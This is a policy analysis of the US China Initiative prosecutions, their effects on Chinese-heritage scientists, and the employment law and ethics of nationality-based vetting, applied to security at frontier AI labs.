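Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published the most thorough outside count of the initiative's cases in MIT Technology Review in December 2021. They started with the Justice Department's press releases, matched them to court records, and added cases that officials had publicly described as part of the initiative. Their database contained 77 cases and 148 individual defendants.

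Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade-secret theft as well as theft meant to benefit a foreign government. Another 23 cases concerned what the journalists called research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties or funding. These made up about half of the new cases in 2020. Of the 148 individuals charged, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the people and institutions charged.

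That conviction rate is not comparable to the much higher federal rate, usually about 90 per cent, because many of the defendants were in China and will probably never appear in an American court. They include the alleged military hackers who stole data from the credit agency Equifax. These defendants count as charged but not convicted, however strong the evidence against them is.

The department's own figures, which it gave The Washington Post in August 2021, were not much more impressive. Since the initiative's launch, it had brought or resolved nine economic espionage cases and seven trade-secret cases, with four convictions or guilty pleas among them. It had also brought 12 cases alleging fraud against universities or funders and obtained four convictions. Two of those four people were a married couple who admitted spending grant money on themselves but did not plead guilty to the charges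 about their Chinese ties.

The share of defendants with Chinese heritage does not prove profiling. Any programme against Chinese espionage would charge mostly Chinese people, even if investigators ignored ancestry. Aloe herself said that profiling is very hard to prove with numbers because it depends on intent. A proper test would require knowing how many scientists hid ties to other countries and were not prosecuted, and nobody has published that number.

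Andrew Kim, a lawyer, examined economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 in a study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. He found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted, MIT Technology Review reported. One would expect this if prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, disputes Kim's data and methods and concludes that nationality, not ethnicity, is what matters in Chinese technology theft.

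Nowrasteh (2021) gives that distinction some support, arguing that native-born Americans of Chinese descent make up a smaller share of spies than of the population. If Mulvenon is right, a rule based on ancestry has no basis in the evidence. A rule based on citizenship would still have the same problem as in the invented lab, where nearly all the Chinese nationals were innocent.

The department objected more to how journalists judged the programme than to their figures. Raimondi complained that a reporter "seemed fixated" on economic espionage, which by her count accounted for 17 of the 75 cases then on the department's list. He had told the reporter that the initiative was never limited to that charge. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks hacking cases fell outside the programme's purpose, but it is less convincing for the grant cases, which officials had justified as a defence against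 technology theft. The department also said that it applied the same standard of proof to China-related cases before and after 2018.

Officials revised the public list within days of the reporters' questions. By Guo's count, they removed 17 cases with 39 defendants and added two cases with five defendants. A spokesman said the department avoids publicising allegations after a court or prosecutor has dismissed them. That is considerate to the defendants, but the removals also took several of the programme's failures off its public record.

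### Two failed prosecutions and a real theft

FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a naturalised US citizen, in January 2021. Prosecutors alleged that he concealed ties to China when he applied for an Energy Department grant in 2017. They charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney for Massachusetts, told a press conference that the allegations suggested loyalty to China as well as greed. Prosecutors also pointed to about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT said the money was for a collaboration between the two institutions, not for Chen himself.

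The fraud charge depended on whether he had been required to disclose those ties. A year after the arrest, the Energy Department told prosecutors that he had not, something they could have asked before having him arrested. The government dropped every charge on 20 January 2022 and admitted that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. He called the 371 days up to then a living hell (Samson (2026), *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). His remark "In the end, you're treated like a spy" opens Yu (2024), *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*.

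An FBI agent came to suspect Anming Hu of espionage after an online search suggested a link to a Chinese talent programme. Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was born in China and had become a Canadian citizen. Agents watched Hu and his son for nearly two years and found no spying. At trial, the agent admitted that he had wrongly told the university that Hu had ties to the Chinese military.

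In February 2020 prosecutors instead charged Hu with wire fraud and false statements for concealing his work with a Beijing university from NASA. Congress had barred NASA from funding collaboration with China, and the issue was whether Hu knew that the ban covered Chinese universities and meant to deceive the agency. He lost his job while the case was pending. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and one juror said she was "pretty horrified by the lack of evidence". Prosecutors asked for a retrial, but in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, finding no harm to NASA and no evidence that Hu had understood the ban to cover Chinese universities.

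Justice Department officials told Guo that the FBI agent was "one bad apple" and that the initiative was not to blame. The agent's conduct was unusually poor, but he did not make the later decisions alone. Prosecutors took the case to trial after two years of surveillance produced no sign of espionage, and they wanted to try Hu again after a jury heard the agent's admissions.

The prosecution of Shannon You, in the same federal district, was the kind of case Sessions had promised. She was a Chinese-born chemist and naturalised US citizen who worked for Coca-Cola in Atlanta and then for Eastman Chemical in Tennessee. Both jobs gave her access to formulas for BPA-free drink-can coatings that several companies had spent about $120 million developing. She copied the formulas and set up a business with a Chinese company to manufacture the coatings. The partners received Chinese government grants,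 and she won an award from a talent programme.

A jury convicted her of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in April 2021, and a judge sentenced her to 14 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a recalculation of the sentence. Like Linwei Ding at Google, she stole to start a business. She was a US citizen, so a bar based on nationality would not have excluded her. The talent programme mattered in her case because prosecutors linked it to secrets she had taken, which they never did for Gang Chen or Hu.

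Another conviction on the department's list depended on help from a Chinese-born employee. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation and asked him for details of jet-engine designs. The engineer agreed to work with the FBI, which used him to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021. The arrest predated the initiative, so the programme deserves little credit for it. The case shows how much an investigation can gain when an employee with ties to China trusts the authorities enough to cooperate.

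### Why the department ended the programme

Matthew Olsen took charge of the National Security Division in November 2021 and soon began reviewing the initiative. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* on 23 February 2022, he announced that it was "not the right approach" (Olsen, 2022). He still thought the Chinese government stood apart from other adversaries, and he promised to keep prosecuting its agents under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

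Olsen believed that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutors' work, and he did not accuse them of bias. But he said that by grouping cases under one country's name, the department "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with racial, ethnic or family ties to China differently. He argued that the resulting loss of trust could weaken national security, because it alienated the communities that Beijing targets.

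He also changed how the department would handle academic cases. The National Security Division would supervise them and weigh the evidence that a researcher had meant to deceive, how important the omission was, and its connection to national or economic security. Prosecutors would consider civil or administrative penalties instead of criminal charges. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old form and settled the matter with the funder would have a good argument against prosecution.

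Critics and defenders of the programme both doubted that much had changed or needed to change. The law firm Dechert concluded that the initiative had ended only in name. The Brennan Center pointed out that the FBI director cited about 2,000 active China investigations both during the initiative and after it. Prosecutors also continued their case against Feng Tao, a chemist in Kansas. Gorski and Toomey (2021) had described his case, like Hu's, as an attempt to turn an employment matter into a crime. An appeals court threw out Tao's last remaining conviction in 2024.

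The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, defended the initiative because it had led to more reporting of previously undisclosed Chinese influence work and tighter control of Chinese involvement in telecommunications. Both results are valuable, but the Justice Department could have achieved them without prosecuting anyone over information on grant forms.

### What happened to scientists

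The most widely cited evidence on the programme's side effects comes from *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Xie, Lin and colleagues. They tracked scientists' employers through the affiliations on more than 200 million papers and surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities.

The number of China-born scientists leaving the United States rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. In a survey, 61 per cent of respondents said they had considered leaving the country, and 45 per cent said they avoided applying for federal grants.

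The fear was evidently widespread, but the survey probably overstates it, since frightened scientists had more reason to answer. Scientists who considered moving also did not necessarily move. The departure figures count actual moves, but they don't show how many the initiative caused. Annual departures had been growing since 2010, when there were about 900, and reached more than 2,600 in 2021. Better-funded Chinese universities, stricter American visa rules and the pandemic could all have contributed.

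Jia and colleagues came closer to measuring cause and effect, though they studied the NIH inquiries, not the prosecutions. They compared two groups of life scientists at American institutions: 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Both groups faced the pandemic and the same general publishing trends, so if the first group's output fell relative to the second's once the inquiries began, the inquiries were a likely cause.

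In the life sciences, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1 per cent fewer papers than they otherwise would have, and citations to their work fell by about 10 per cent. For someone who writes six papers a year, the first figure amounts to one lost paper every eight years. The fall in citations is more serious, although some of it may reflect the loss of Chinese readers rather than weaker research. Output began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic, and Asian scientists were affected more than others. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become reluctant to start projects with colleagues in China and had moved to other topics, which hurt their work to some extent.

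Research in China suffered too. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, used Scopus, a large database of publications, to follow Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the initiative. After 2018 the average quality of their publications fell, and so did the quality of their co-authors. A China hawk could reasonably count that as a benefit, though Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the NIH inquiries grew more slowly in both countries.

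The harm extended to people whom prosecutors never charged. Samson reports that Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, died by suicide in July 2024 after a long investigation. The following month, in a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box*, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that government action had the unintended effect of "creating a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

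### Qian Xuesen and Wen Ho Lee

Two older cases often come up in this debate. One is that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese citizen who came to the United States as a student in 1935, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied, and the army withdrew his clearance. When he tried to leave for China, the government detained him and then kept him under restrictions for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955, during negotiations over American prisoners in China, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who knew him, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". No one ever proved that Qian had spied. China had Soviet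 help with its first missiles and might have built them without him, but the United States lost an expert to its rival when it could have kept him.

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born US citizen, worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. In the late 1990s, investigators looking for the source of a suspected leak of warhead secrets to China settled on him early and neglected other possibilities. The government indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling data but never charged him with passing secrets to China. It held him in solitary confinement for nine months, then accepted a guilty plea to a single count in September 2000. The judge apologised to him from the bench. The Cato Institute describes the case as a warning that the founders of the China Initiative ignored. Lee had copied weapons codes onto unsecured computers and portable tapes, so Kuo goes too far in considering the plea close to a complete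 exoneration. Los Alamos had a serious security problem that it could have found by monitoring its computers, regardless of who was using them.

### Attempts to revive the programme

Republicans in the House of Representatives have tried repeatedly to bring the initiative back. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate never took it up. A year later the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending bill that would have had the National Security Division re-establish an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, said the bill "stands firm against Communist China's theft of American technology", according to NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. Lawmakers removed the provision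 in January 2026, after 82 groups supported a letter against it.

The department does not need a new law to investigate more scientists. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, told an online panel that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that Fisher had seen a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China, including searches of homes and stops at the border. Most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher represents people under investigation and was speaking to the Asian-American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on their behalf, so figures are needed to confirm his impression. If he is right, Congress will find it harder to debate the return of the programme's methods than to debate a named bill.

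### Which lessons apply to an AI lab

Unlike a prosecutor, a lab can refuse someone access to its models without accusing them of a crime, and the employee may keep a salary and will not go to prison. A lab therefore needs less proof than a criminal court does. A failed prosecution means only that the government could not prove a crime, so a cautious employer may still have been right to ask questions.

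Gang Chen and Hu mostly did research they intended to publish, so it was never clear what their alleged concealment had endangered. But a frontier lab has valuable secrets, so an undisclosed job with a Chinese competitor would matter there even if no government form had asked about it. The SL5 Task Force's draft rules on reporting outside work and foreign contacts are easier to defend than a fraud charge over an ambiguous form, if the lab tells employees exactly what to report.

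The measured effects on scientists do not apply directly to the labs either. Xie and colleagues surveyed university professors, and Jia and colleagues studied biologists and medical researchers who depended on federal grants. AI researchers at private companies do not need those grants and may have more employers to choose from. An access rule might drive away fewer of them than an FBI investigation would, or it might drive away more because they can move easily. The labs' losses would depend on how much they rely on immigrants, which a later section examines.

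The initiative's shift towards prosecuting paperwork violations is a more direct warning. Late travel reports and forgotten side jobs are more common than spying and easier to catch. If a lab judges its security team by the number of cases it brings, the team will find plenty of violations among employees with families and former colleagues abroad, because they have the most to report. The lab could punish many Chinese researchers for mistakes without becoming any safer. It would do better to ask, as Olsen told prosecutors to do, whether the person meant to deceive and whether the omission put anything important at risk.

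Olsen's leniency towards voluntary corrections would also suit a lab. An engineer who forgot to mention a consulting job in Shenzhen is more likely to admit it if she won't be fired for it. A country-based rule could discourage employees from reporting an approach by a foreign officer, just as it could discourage them from reporting threats against relatives.

A lab's employees are worse off than the scientists in these cases in one respect, because a mistake about them could go uncorrected if the lab acted on a confidential government recommendation. Hu's lawyers could question the FBI agent under oath, which is how the public learned that the agent had given the university false information.

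## When vetting becomes discrimination

A lab that keeps some employees away from sensitive work also has to obey employment law. How much freedom it has depends on the wording of the rule and on whether the government required it. American law distinguishes between:

- **Citizenship rules**, which depend on a person's legal status. A lab might close a job to everyone who is not a US citizen.
- **National-origin rules**, which depend on where a person or the person's ancestors came from. A lab might refuse to hire anyone born in China.
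- **Neutral rules that fall mostly on one group.** A limit on regular contact with people in China mentions neither citizenship nor birthplace, but it would affect far more Chinese-born researchers than others.

A ban on Chinese citizens does not fit neatly into this list. It depends on citizenship, but only on the citizenship of one country.

### Title VII and national origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers hiring, firing and working conditions, and it protects visa holders as well as citizens. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* that an employee who challenges a transfer needs to show only some harm, not serious harm. A researcher who kept her salary but lost access to the models she worked on could probably meet that test.

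A ban on people born in China would plainly break this law, even if a lab applied it only to its most secret projects. A ban on all non-citizens does not necessarily break it, because of the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing*. Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, had applied to be a seamstress at a company that hired only US citizens. The court ruled against her. Nearly all the company's workers in San Antonio were of Mexican ancestry, so the company evidently had no objection to her origin. But the court warned that a citizenship rule is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

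A lab that excluded only Chinese citizens would find it harder to rely on *Espinoza*. A green-card holder from Shanghai and one from Toronto have the same legal status in the United States, but the lab would treat them differently because of the country they came from. A court could well decide that the lab was using citizenship as a proxy for national origin, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on such a case.

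Title VII has a national-security exception that lets an employer turn down or dismiss someone who has not met a security requirement for the job or for entry to the workplace. The requirement must belong to a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. The standard example is a job that requires a clearance. A lab's own fear of Chinese espionage does not qualify, even if it is reasonable.

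### Section 1324b and citizenship

*Espinoza* left employers free to turn away lawful immigrants for not being citizens. Congress partly closed that gap in 1986, when it also made employers check whether new staff could legally work. It worried that the checks would lead cautious employers to avoid anyone who looked or sounded foreign, according to the American Immigration Council's *Department of Justice Issues Final Rule About Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices*. It therefore banned discrimination by citizenship status as well as by national origin, in section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code. Title VII already covers national origin at any company the size of a frontier lab, so only the ban on citizenship discrimination matters here.

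That ban protects US citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, but not people on work visas. Green-card holders lose its protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years. This is a particular risk for Chinese researchers, because naturalising would cost them their Chinese citizenship. Zhou, the green-card holder among the three imaginary engineers, might have put off applying for that reason.

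Lin, who is on a work visa, may have another remedy. A civil-rights law from 1866, now section 1981 of title 42, gives everyone the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. Some federal courts have let non-citizens use it to sue private employers that rejected them for their immigration status.

Section 1324b, in the Justice Department's *Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices* (2007), applies to hiring, recruitment for a fee and dismissal, but does not mention working conditions. A lab could therefore break this law by refusing to hire Zhou because she was not a citizen, but might not break it by hiring her and denying her access to the weights. She would have to challenge that restriction under Title VII instead.

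Employers are allowed to discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Unfair Immigration-related Employment Practices*. The Justice Department (2019) called such requirements "rare" in a guide for employers, republished by a law firm, and told employers to check the legal basis carefully before relying on one.

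### Employers who went further than export law required

Vetting most often becomes discrimination when companies misread export law. A company knows it may not show controlled technology to a "foreign person", assumes the term means anyone who is not a US citizen, and advertises for citizens only. This excludes green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum, whom export law does not restrict.

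The Justice Department has settled several cases of this kind. The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after it restricted a document-review project involving ITAR data to US citizens with no other citizenship. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 over job advertisements that required US citizenship or, in some cases, a green card. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after it combined its export checks with its checks on permission to work and required green-card holders to produce foreign passports. These are small sums for large companies, and the bad publicity may have cost them more.

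The Justice Department's best-known case of this type was against the rocket company SpaceX, and the department later sought to drop it. In August 2023 the department announced a lawsuit accusing SpaceX of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, and of refusing to hire them, from at least September 2018 to May 2022. The complaint alleged that SpaceX had "wrongly" claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents, according to JURIST's *US DOJ seeks to drop lawsuit accusing SpaceX of immigrant discrimination* (2025).

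SpaceX sued to stop the proceedings, arguing that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional, and a federal court in Texas halted them in November 2023 (Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025)). In February 2025, when Musk was working for President Trump, the department asked to drop the case. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the administrative judge dismissed it "with prejudice" on 24 February, so the department cannot bring the same claims again.

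No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, so the case did not weaken the department's reading of export law. Enforcement is less certain, because another employer could challenge the administrative judges in the same way and the current administration may have little interest in such cases. Rejected applicants can still file their own complaints.

### Neutral rules that fall mostly on one group

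Under Title VII, an employee can also challenge a neutral rule that excludes far more people of one national origin than of others. The employer then has to show that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer shows this, the employee can still win by identifying a less harmful rule that would have worked as well and that the employer refused to adopt.

A lab would have a good defence for asking about foreign contacts before it let anyone copy model weights, but a poor one for asking its catering staff the same questions. Graded vetting is therefore easier to defend than one intrusive check for the whole company. The lab's defence would also depend on how it used the answers. If it rejected everyone who regularly phoned relatives in China, an employee could point to the clearance system, where officials weigh such ties individually, as a less harmful alternative.

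President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about unequal effects, but employees can still bring them. If managers chose a neutral rule because it would remove Chinese staff, a court would treat the rule as intentional discrimination.

### Acting alone and acting under orders

A lab that excludes Chinese citizens on its own initiative risks a lawsuit, while one that follows a binding government order may be protected.

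| Rule | Lab adopts it voluntarily | Government requires it |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens only | Likely breach of section 1324b if it closes jobs to protected immigrants | Allowed, if a law, regulation, executive order or contract requires it |
| No Chinese citizens | Serious risk under Title VII; section 1324b may also apply | Probably protected, but only as far as the requirement goes |
| Nobody of Chinese birth or descent | Unlawful | The order itself would face a strong constitutional challenge |
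| Checks on foreign contacts, matched to the job | Defensible if the job justifies them | Safer still |

The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows the limits of this protection. Lin, who needed a licence while the order was in force, would have had a weak case over losing access. But the order did not cover Zhou or require Anthropic to dismiss anyone. A company that fired green-card holders to be safe would have repeated the mistake behind the settlements.

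A lab has less legal protection when it follows government advice than when it obeys an order. Agencies may now help willing companies vet their staff, but the companies don't have to follow the agencies' recommendations. A lab that rejected a series of Chinese researchers on such advice might have to defend each decision as its own, without being able to show the court what the government knew.

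A lab that privately wanted a nationality bar would therefore be safer asking the government to impose one than adopting it openly. Officials answerable to Congress and the courts would then make the decision, but it would also bind labs that thought the bar unnecessary.

### California's rules on background reports

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports that companies buy from outside investigators. These reports cover a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. A candidate who sues over a violation can recover actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater.

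Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) said that the California act in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared" with a candidate. Such a report might reveal that investigators had linked a recruiter to Chinese intelligence, or how they knew. A spy who read it would learn what to hide next time. He asked Congress to override the act and give technology companies federal authority to run these checks.

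Support for clearer authority extends beyond China hawks. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, urged Congress in May 2025 to make risk-reducing practices such as personnel vetting legally possible, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech's summary of her testimony.

But Lyons overstates the obstacle. The act requires disclosure but does not prohibit the check. Its main duties apply to reports from outside agencies, so a lab can avoid most of them by using its own investigators, and several labs have recruited people from the intelligence services. The act also relaxes the rules on notice and permission when an employer suspects an employee of misconduct. Overriding the act would not end disclosure either, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires most employers to show candidates an outside background report before rejecting them based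 on it.

The best reason to keep the California act is that reports contain mistakes. Many Chinese people share the same few surnames, and different Chinese names can be spelled the same in English. An investigator could easily attribute someone else's military research to the engineer being vetted. She is the person most likely to notice the mistake, but only if she sees the report. The FBI agent's false information about Anming Hu, for example, became known only because Hu went to trial.

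Khawam and Schnabel propose a compromise in Just Security. Congress would override the procedural requirements that cause the problem, but only for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies, and would leave the act's other protections in place. They do not specify what an affected candidate would receive instead. A sensible minimum would be the facts about the candidate's own life that counted against her, such as an employer, an address or a relative's job. A lab could disclose those facts without revealing its sources, and let her correct them.

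### Can a true statistic justify unequal treatment?

A restriction that the law permits may still be morally wrong. Even if Chinese nationals at a lab were more likely to spy than their colleagues, nearly all of them would be innocent, given the base rates discussed earlier. A nationality rule would burden those innocent people because of what a few others might do.

People who defend such rules can point out that every institution relies on generalisations. Insurers charge young drivers more, although most of them will not crash this year. The philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to police stops in *Racial Profiling* (2004). They argued that if a group's members commit a certain crime more often, and stopping them more often reduces that crime, the practice can be justified. In their view, much of the hurt comes from the wider racism that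 a stop brings to mind, so ending the stops would remove less of it than critics expect. The philosopher Annabelle Lever replied in *Why Racial Profiling Is Hard to Justify* (2005) that the harm of profiling cannot be separated so neatly from the harm of wider racism, because profiling itself strengthens the public association between a group and crime.

Risse and Zeckhauser's defence applies more easily to an extra interview than to a ban, because a rule that does more harm to innocent people has to improve security more to be justified. A driver whom the police stop and release loses a few minutes, while a researcher whom a lab shuts out of its best models may lose the work that brought her to the United States.

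China hawks have a serious answer. If stolen AI could decide a war, the harm to the careers of a few thousand well-paid people might seem small by comparison, especially as most could find other good jobs. But stakes that high are also a reason to scrutinise every employee who could do the damage, including Americans. A lab that excluded its Chinese staff altogether while sparing its American staff an unpleasant interview would be placing the burden of everybody's safety on one group.

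A rule based on citizenship is easier to defend than one based on ancestry. Citizenship is a legal tie to a state, with duties attached, and governments routinely treat foreigners differently in matters of security. Ancestry carries no such duties, and nobody can change it. Yet the usual argument for a citizenship rule is that the Chinese government may threaten a researcher's family, and a lab that acts on this argument penalises her because she might become the victim of a crime.

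Asking a researcher about family ties also involves a generalisation, but unlike a ban without waivers, it lets her give answers that could affect the decision. She can show that her parents have moved abroad or that she reported an approach last year.

One way to treat innocent people fairly is to have everyone share the burden of screening. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar who generally defends generalisations, suggested in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that it may be worth making every airline passenger wait longer to avoid singling out an ethnic group. A lab could likewise apply the same checks to everyone with the same access, although its security team would have many more false alarms to investigate. If the lab still had to exclude a researcher, it could explain why, allow an appeal to someone who had not made the decision, offer comparable work at the same pay,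 and set a date to review the case.

### Suspicion inside Silicon Valley

Criminal investigations, as well as formal rules, can affect Chinese employees. The Los Angeles Times (2020) interviewed Zhang Lelin, a Chinese software engineer at Amazon who became uneasy after FBI agents raided a Chinese neighbour's home. Zhang wondered whether the authorities had staged the raid to "send out a message" to other Chinese tech workers. The neighbour, a former Apple engineer, later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, so the raid had a sound basis, but it still frightened people who had done nothing wrong.

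Suspicion grew as politicians began to treat AI as a contest with China. The journalist Jasmine Sun reported on this suspicion for Business Insider and published further notes in *spy mania!* on jasmi.news. A dance partner in a bar called one of her interviewees a "honeypot", meaning a spy who seduces her targets. Sun also saw many social media posts warning men that any attractive Chinese woman who spoke to them was probably a spy. She accepts that Silicon Valley probably has Chinese spies, but objects to people accusing strangers online.

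The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive revived the stereotype in November 2026. April Moh, a board member of the civil-rights group Stand with Asian Americans, told the Associated Press that colleagues had questioned women in technology about laptop security when they visited China. Someone had jokingly asked another woman whether she was a spy (ABC News' *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal* (2026)). These are a few anecdotes, and nobody has measured how common such treatment is at AI labs.

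Taking a work laptop to China is a risk whoever carries it, but the same precaution can be reasonable or insulting depending on how a lab applies it. If the lab issues clean travel devices to everyone, a Chinese-born engineer gets the same instruction as her colleagues. Without a policy, her colleagues may decide for themselves whom to question.

### Civil-rights groups and their opponents

No major Asian American group appears to have published a detailed position on vetting at AI labs. Their statements in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern universities, visas, prosecutions and the Nvidia affair, but some of their principles also apply to labs. In May 2025 the Asian Law Caucus' *Trump’s New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans’ Core Values* condemned the government's plan to revoke Chinese students' visas because it targeted people by nationality "rather than any individual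 actions". The group also insisted on notice and an opportunity to be heard. Graded vetting with a right of reply could satisfy both principles, but a lab's nationality bar would violate them.

These groups do not oppose security measures as such. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2026) promotes research security that also supports the scientific workforce. In April 2026 it publicised a letter from two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Grace Meng, encouraging the National Science Foundation to continue its work to protect research.

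After the Nvidia story broke, the Asian American Journalists Association asked the media to take care in covering China, national security, and people of Chinese and Taiwanese origin, according to *Et revoilà la “péril jaune”?* (Marthoz, 2026). Rachel Lee, the president of Stand with Asian Americans, told the Associated Press that the affair was part of a long-standing narrative of Asians as "perpetual foreigners, untrustworthy, disloyal".

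Some supporters of tighter security reply that fear of such accusations protects spies. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, interviewed more than a dozen students, academics and China experts and concluded that China was running a widespread intelligence-gathering campaign at Stanford. It blamed a "culture of silence" about the problem on allegations of racial profiling, along with Chinese repression and funding. Most of the interviewees were anonymous, so readers cannot check their accounts, but it is plausible that fear of accusations discourages reporting. A manager who fears a discrimination complaint may ignore odd behaviour by a Chinese employee that he would report in anyone else. Clear rules about conduct would help him, because he could report an undisclosed second job without mentioning where the employee came from.

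Lyons gives the fullest reply from the side that wants tougher measures. He says Chinese nationals are often the "first victims" of Beijing's system, which uses legal compulsion, pressure on families and bans on leaving the country. He wants Congress to target the party-state, not Chinese people, and he calls America's ability to attract Chinese talent a decisive advantage. He argues that researchers under pressure should be able to report it and receive protection instead of prosecution. He would also offer money or immigration benefits to people who expose recruitment programmes and front companies.

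Lyons's main alternative to judging people by nationality is to look at who pays them. The government would publicly designate particular talent programmes and companies as espionage organisations, and make it a crime to knowingly accept payment from one. A lab that found such a payment would have grounds to dismiss the employee without proving theft. Lyons gives Charles Lieber as an example of someone this would catch. In 2021 a jury convicted Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have affected Lieber, who was born in America.

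The proposal has risks of its own. Officials could designate organisations on secret evidence, and a researcher who had openly taken a Chinese grant years earlier might panic when its funder appeared on the list. Lyons also claims that Chinese citizens face imprisonment if they refuse their government's requests, which goes further than the wording of the National Intelligence Law. But he does not ask for a nationality bar, and his proposals would punish people, whether American or Chinese, for taking money from a designated organisation.

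## How far the labs depend on immigrant researchers

A frontier lab that barred foreign nationals from its best models would lose much of the work those employees do. The labs do not publish how many foreign nationals they employ, as Just Security notes, so nobody outside them knows how many people would be shut out. Analysts have instead counted the people who write AI papers, since their education and employers are easier to trace. These counts show that American AI research relies heavily on people who grew up abroad, above all in China, but not how many employees of OpenAI or Anthropic hold a foreign passport.

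### Who does AI research in the United States

The best-known figure is that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published in July 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET listed the 100 researchers at American institutions with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines output and citations. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, ten from Britain and nine from Taiwan.

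CSET's finding is a weak guide to a frontier lab in 2026. About 74 per cent of the 217 researchers worked at universities when they published, and most were late in their careers or retired. The category includes anyone who earned a degree abroad, so an American with an Oxford doctorate could count. CSET also had no data on immigration status. Many of these researchers may have become US citizens long ago, and a bar on foreign nationals would not affect those who had.

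MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute in Chicago, sorted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, by the country of their first degree. Its last tracker, announced in the Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024), covered the 2022 conference. China accounted for 47 per cent of these researchers, up from 29 per cent in 2019. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 per cent of those working at American organisations had Chinese first degrees, about the same share as had American ones.

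MacroPolo has since closed, but Damien Ma, who used to work there, repeated the exercise with Binyi Yang in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), they traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 NeurIPS 2025 authors from first degree to current employer, using career histories that the authors had entered themselves. The Economist separately checked a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. The two counts were close, and the table compares them with earlier years.

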